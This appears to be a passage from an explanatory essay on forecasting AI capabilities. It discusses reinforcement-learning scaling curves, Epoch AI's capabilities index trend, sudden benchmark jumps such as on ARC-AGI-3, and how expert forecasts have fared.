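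In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one chip) and continued training to 100,000. The success rate stayed close to the curve. They did the same for a larger model, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

Technical choices that seem minor can change the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic for the last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some training methods did better than others at first but had lower ceilings. A developer can use the curves to spot such methods before paying for a full run, but a curve fitted to one method may not apply to another.

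The forecasts were also fairly short, covering a doubling or tripling of compute in runs that were already well under way. Forecasting from only the beginning of the curve is harder. When C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (A − R0)(C/M)^B, so a high ceiling (A) with a late midpoint (M) can look the same as a low ceiling with an early one. The table compares two invented curves with B = 2.

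| GPU-hours | Gain if the maximum is 20 points and the midpoint 10,000 hours | Gain if the maximum is 80 points and the midpoint 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 40 |
| 40,000 | 19 | 64 |

No realistic test could tell the two models apart at 2,500 hours, although one will eventually gain more than three times as much as the other. Khatri and colleagues also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most of their fits because including them made the curves less stable.

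Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a law in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed data very well. Extrapolations up to about twice the observed compute were highly reliable in mathematics, but their reliability varied more in coding and planning. The linear law has no ceiling, so the two predictions must eventually diverge, but the paper notes that the plateau usually appears only after more training than most researchers can afford.

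Khatri and colleagues measured success on new problems from the collection they used for training. This makes the curve cleaner, but most people want to know how a model will do on other tasks. In runs with small batches, performance on the collection kept improving after it had stalled on other benchmarks. They leave a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning for future work. Without such a law, developers can't yet calculate a final model's abilities from its total training budget.

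### A steady index and uneven tests

The most regular public record of frontier models plots their general ability against time. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 about 138 in February 2025, and GPT-5 exactly 150 that August. Ranking the last two by compute would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

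According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the scores at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

Two later models provide a test of the 14-point line, which Epoch AI fitted to data from 1 September 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The line gives 165.3 for that date, and Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The line gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval that ends at about 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead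 of the line.

The line and the newer scores may come from different versions of the index, which would make the comparison inexact. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index. Two models are also too few to show whether progress has sped up again.

Scores on particular tests can jump even when the index rises steadily. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating each benchmark's score to the index, and some of these curves are much steeper than others. At 14 index points a year, a score that rises from 10% to 90% over 4 points does so in about three and a half months. The same rise spread over 28 points takes two years.

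ARC-AGI-3 was one of the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly. It is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published it in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*. The best model at the time scored 0.50%, after a correction in April. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Over the same six months, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 7 or 8 points. In March, nobody could have fitted a useful curve to predict ARC-AGI-3 scores from the index, because every model still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

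Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, between those dates, which makes the rise look less sudden. The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the fairest basis for comparison with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing long tasks. A forecaster in March would have had to specify the harness for the prediction to be checkable.

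Progress in cybersecurity has also been faster than some trends predicted. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had substantially exceeded its earlier trends. Bogaart and colleagues describe a newer controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A single test without earlier scores can't show whether this ability appeared suddenly.

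An average can also hide differences between models at the same level. Lee calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who had correctly predicted Astra's overall score of 166 would not have known that it was ahead of that model in one field and behind in the other.

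### Trends over time are not forecasts from training

Epoch AI's line takes only a date as input. It can be accurate without any knowledge of compute, data, loss or the inside of a network, as long as the industry as a whole keeps improving at a similar rate. GPT-5 illustrates the difference. The line gives 150.1 for the date of its release, almost exactly its score, although it probably used less training compute than the model before it. (GPT-5 was one of the models used to fit the line, so this is a description and not a successful forecast.)

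Correctly predicting when models will reach a given score is not evidence for or against the idea that lower-level quantities determine abilities, because a steady trend in scores could come from steady growth in compute or from a series of unrelated improvements in algorithms and data. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need to know what went into each model, which developers mostly keep secret.

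The two kinds of forecast also have different uses. A trend over time can help a government estimate when some company will have a model at a given level. A developer deciding whether to start a particular training run needs to know what that run will produce, and a forecast based only on the date would be the same for a large run and a small one. The developer can use the trend as a starting estimate but needs training quantities to adjust it.

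A trend over time can also break when developers change how they train models. Extending the line for models without reasoning training to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, which is 12 points below GPT-5. The change began in September 2024 with o1-mini, which scored 6.6 points above the previous record, or about a year's progress at the old rate. A forecaster with only the earlier scores would have had little reason to expect the new rate. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for such a break in four measures of capability and found evidence of one in the index and some of the others, though finding a break afterwards doesn't show how to predict the next one.

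Even when the trend holds, the range of likely outcomes is wide. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176, a gap equal to about eight and a half months of progress at the current rate. That difference could matter a lot to a developer preparing safeguards.

### How experts have done

Experts' recent forecasts have tended to be too low, even though experts can combine trends with knowledge that formulas leave out, such as which training methods look promising. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

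Experts could have underestimated progress without any sudden jumps. Someone who expected the index to keep rising by 6 points a year would have underestimated it by more each year, even though it rose smoothly. Experts may also have expected less investment or slower improvements in training. Such an underestimate is weak evidence about whether better information on a model's training would have predicted its abilities.

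Many of the best-known expert forecasts can't be scored yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. These dates assume that it arrives before 2100 and define it as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates don't indicate which abilities will arrive first. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, but Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's range within one to three years, which leaves little time to build up a forecasting record on any single test.

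### What public scores reveal about emergence

The success or failure of a forecast does not show which kind of emergence was involved. Researchers would have to disable or replace parts of Astra's network to find out whether its result on ARC-AGI-3 came from a new mechanism, and only OpenAI can do that. They would also want smaller models trained the same way and several runs with different seeds. The public has only the scores of successive releases, and a large improvement could come from any difference between the releases or from the scoring rule.

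Theory-relative emergence is easier to assess, but it depends on whose information we consider. GPT-4's success rate on most HumanEval problems was emergent relative to public information in early 2023, because outsiders had neither the small models nor the compute figures. It wasn't emergent relative to OpenAI's information, because its researchers had made a good estimate in advance. OpenAI had the same small models for Hindsight Neglect, but still gave it as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.
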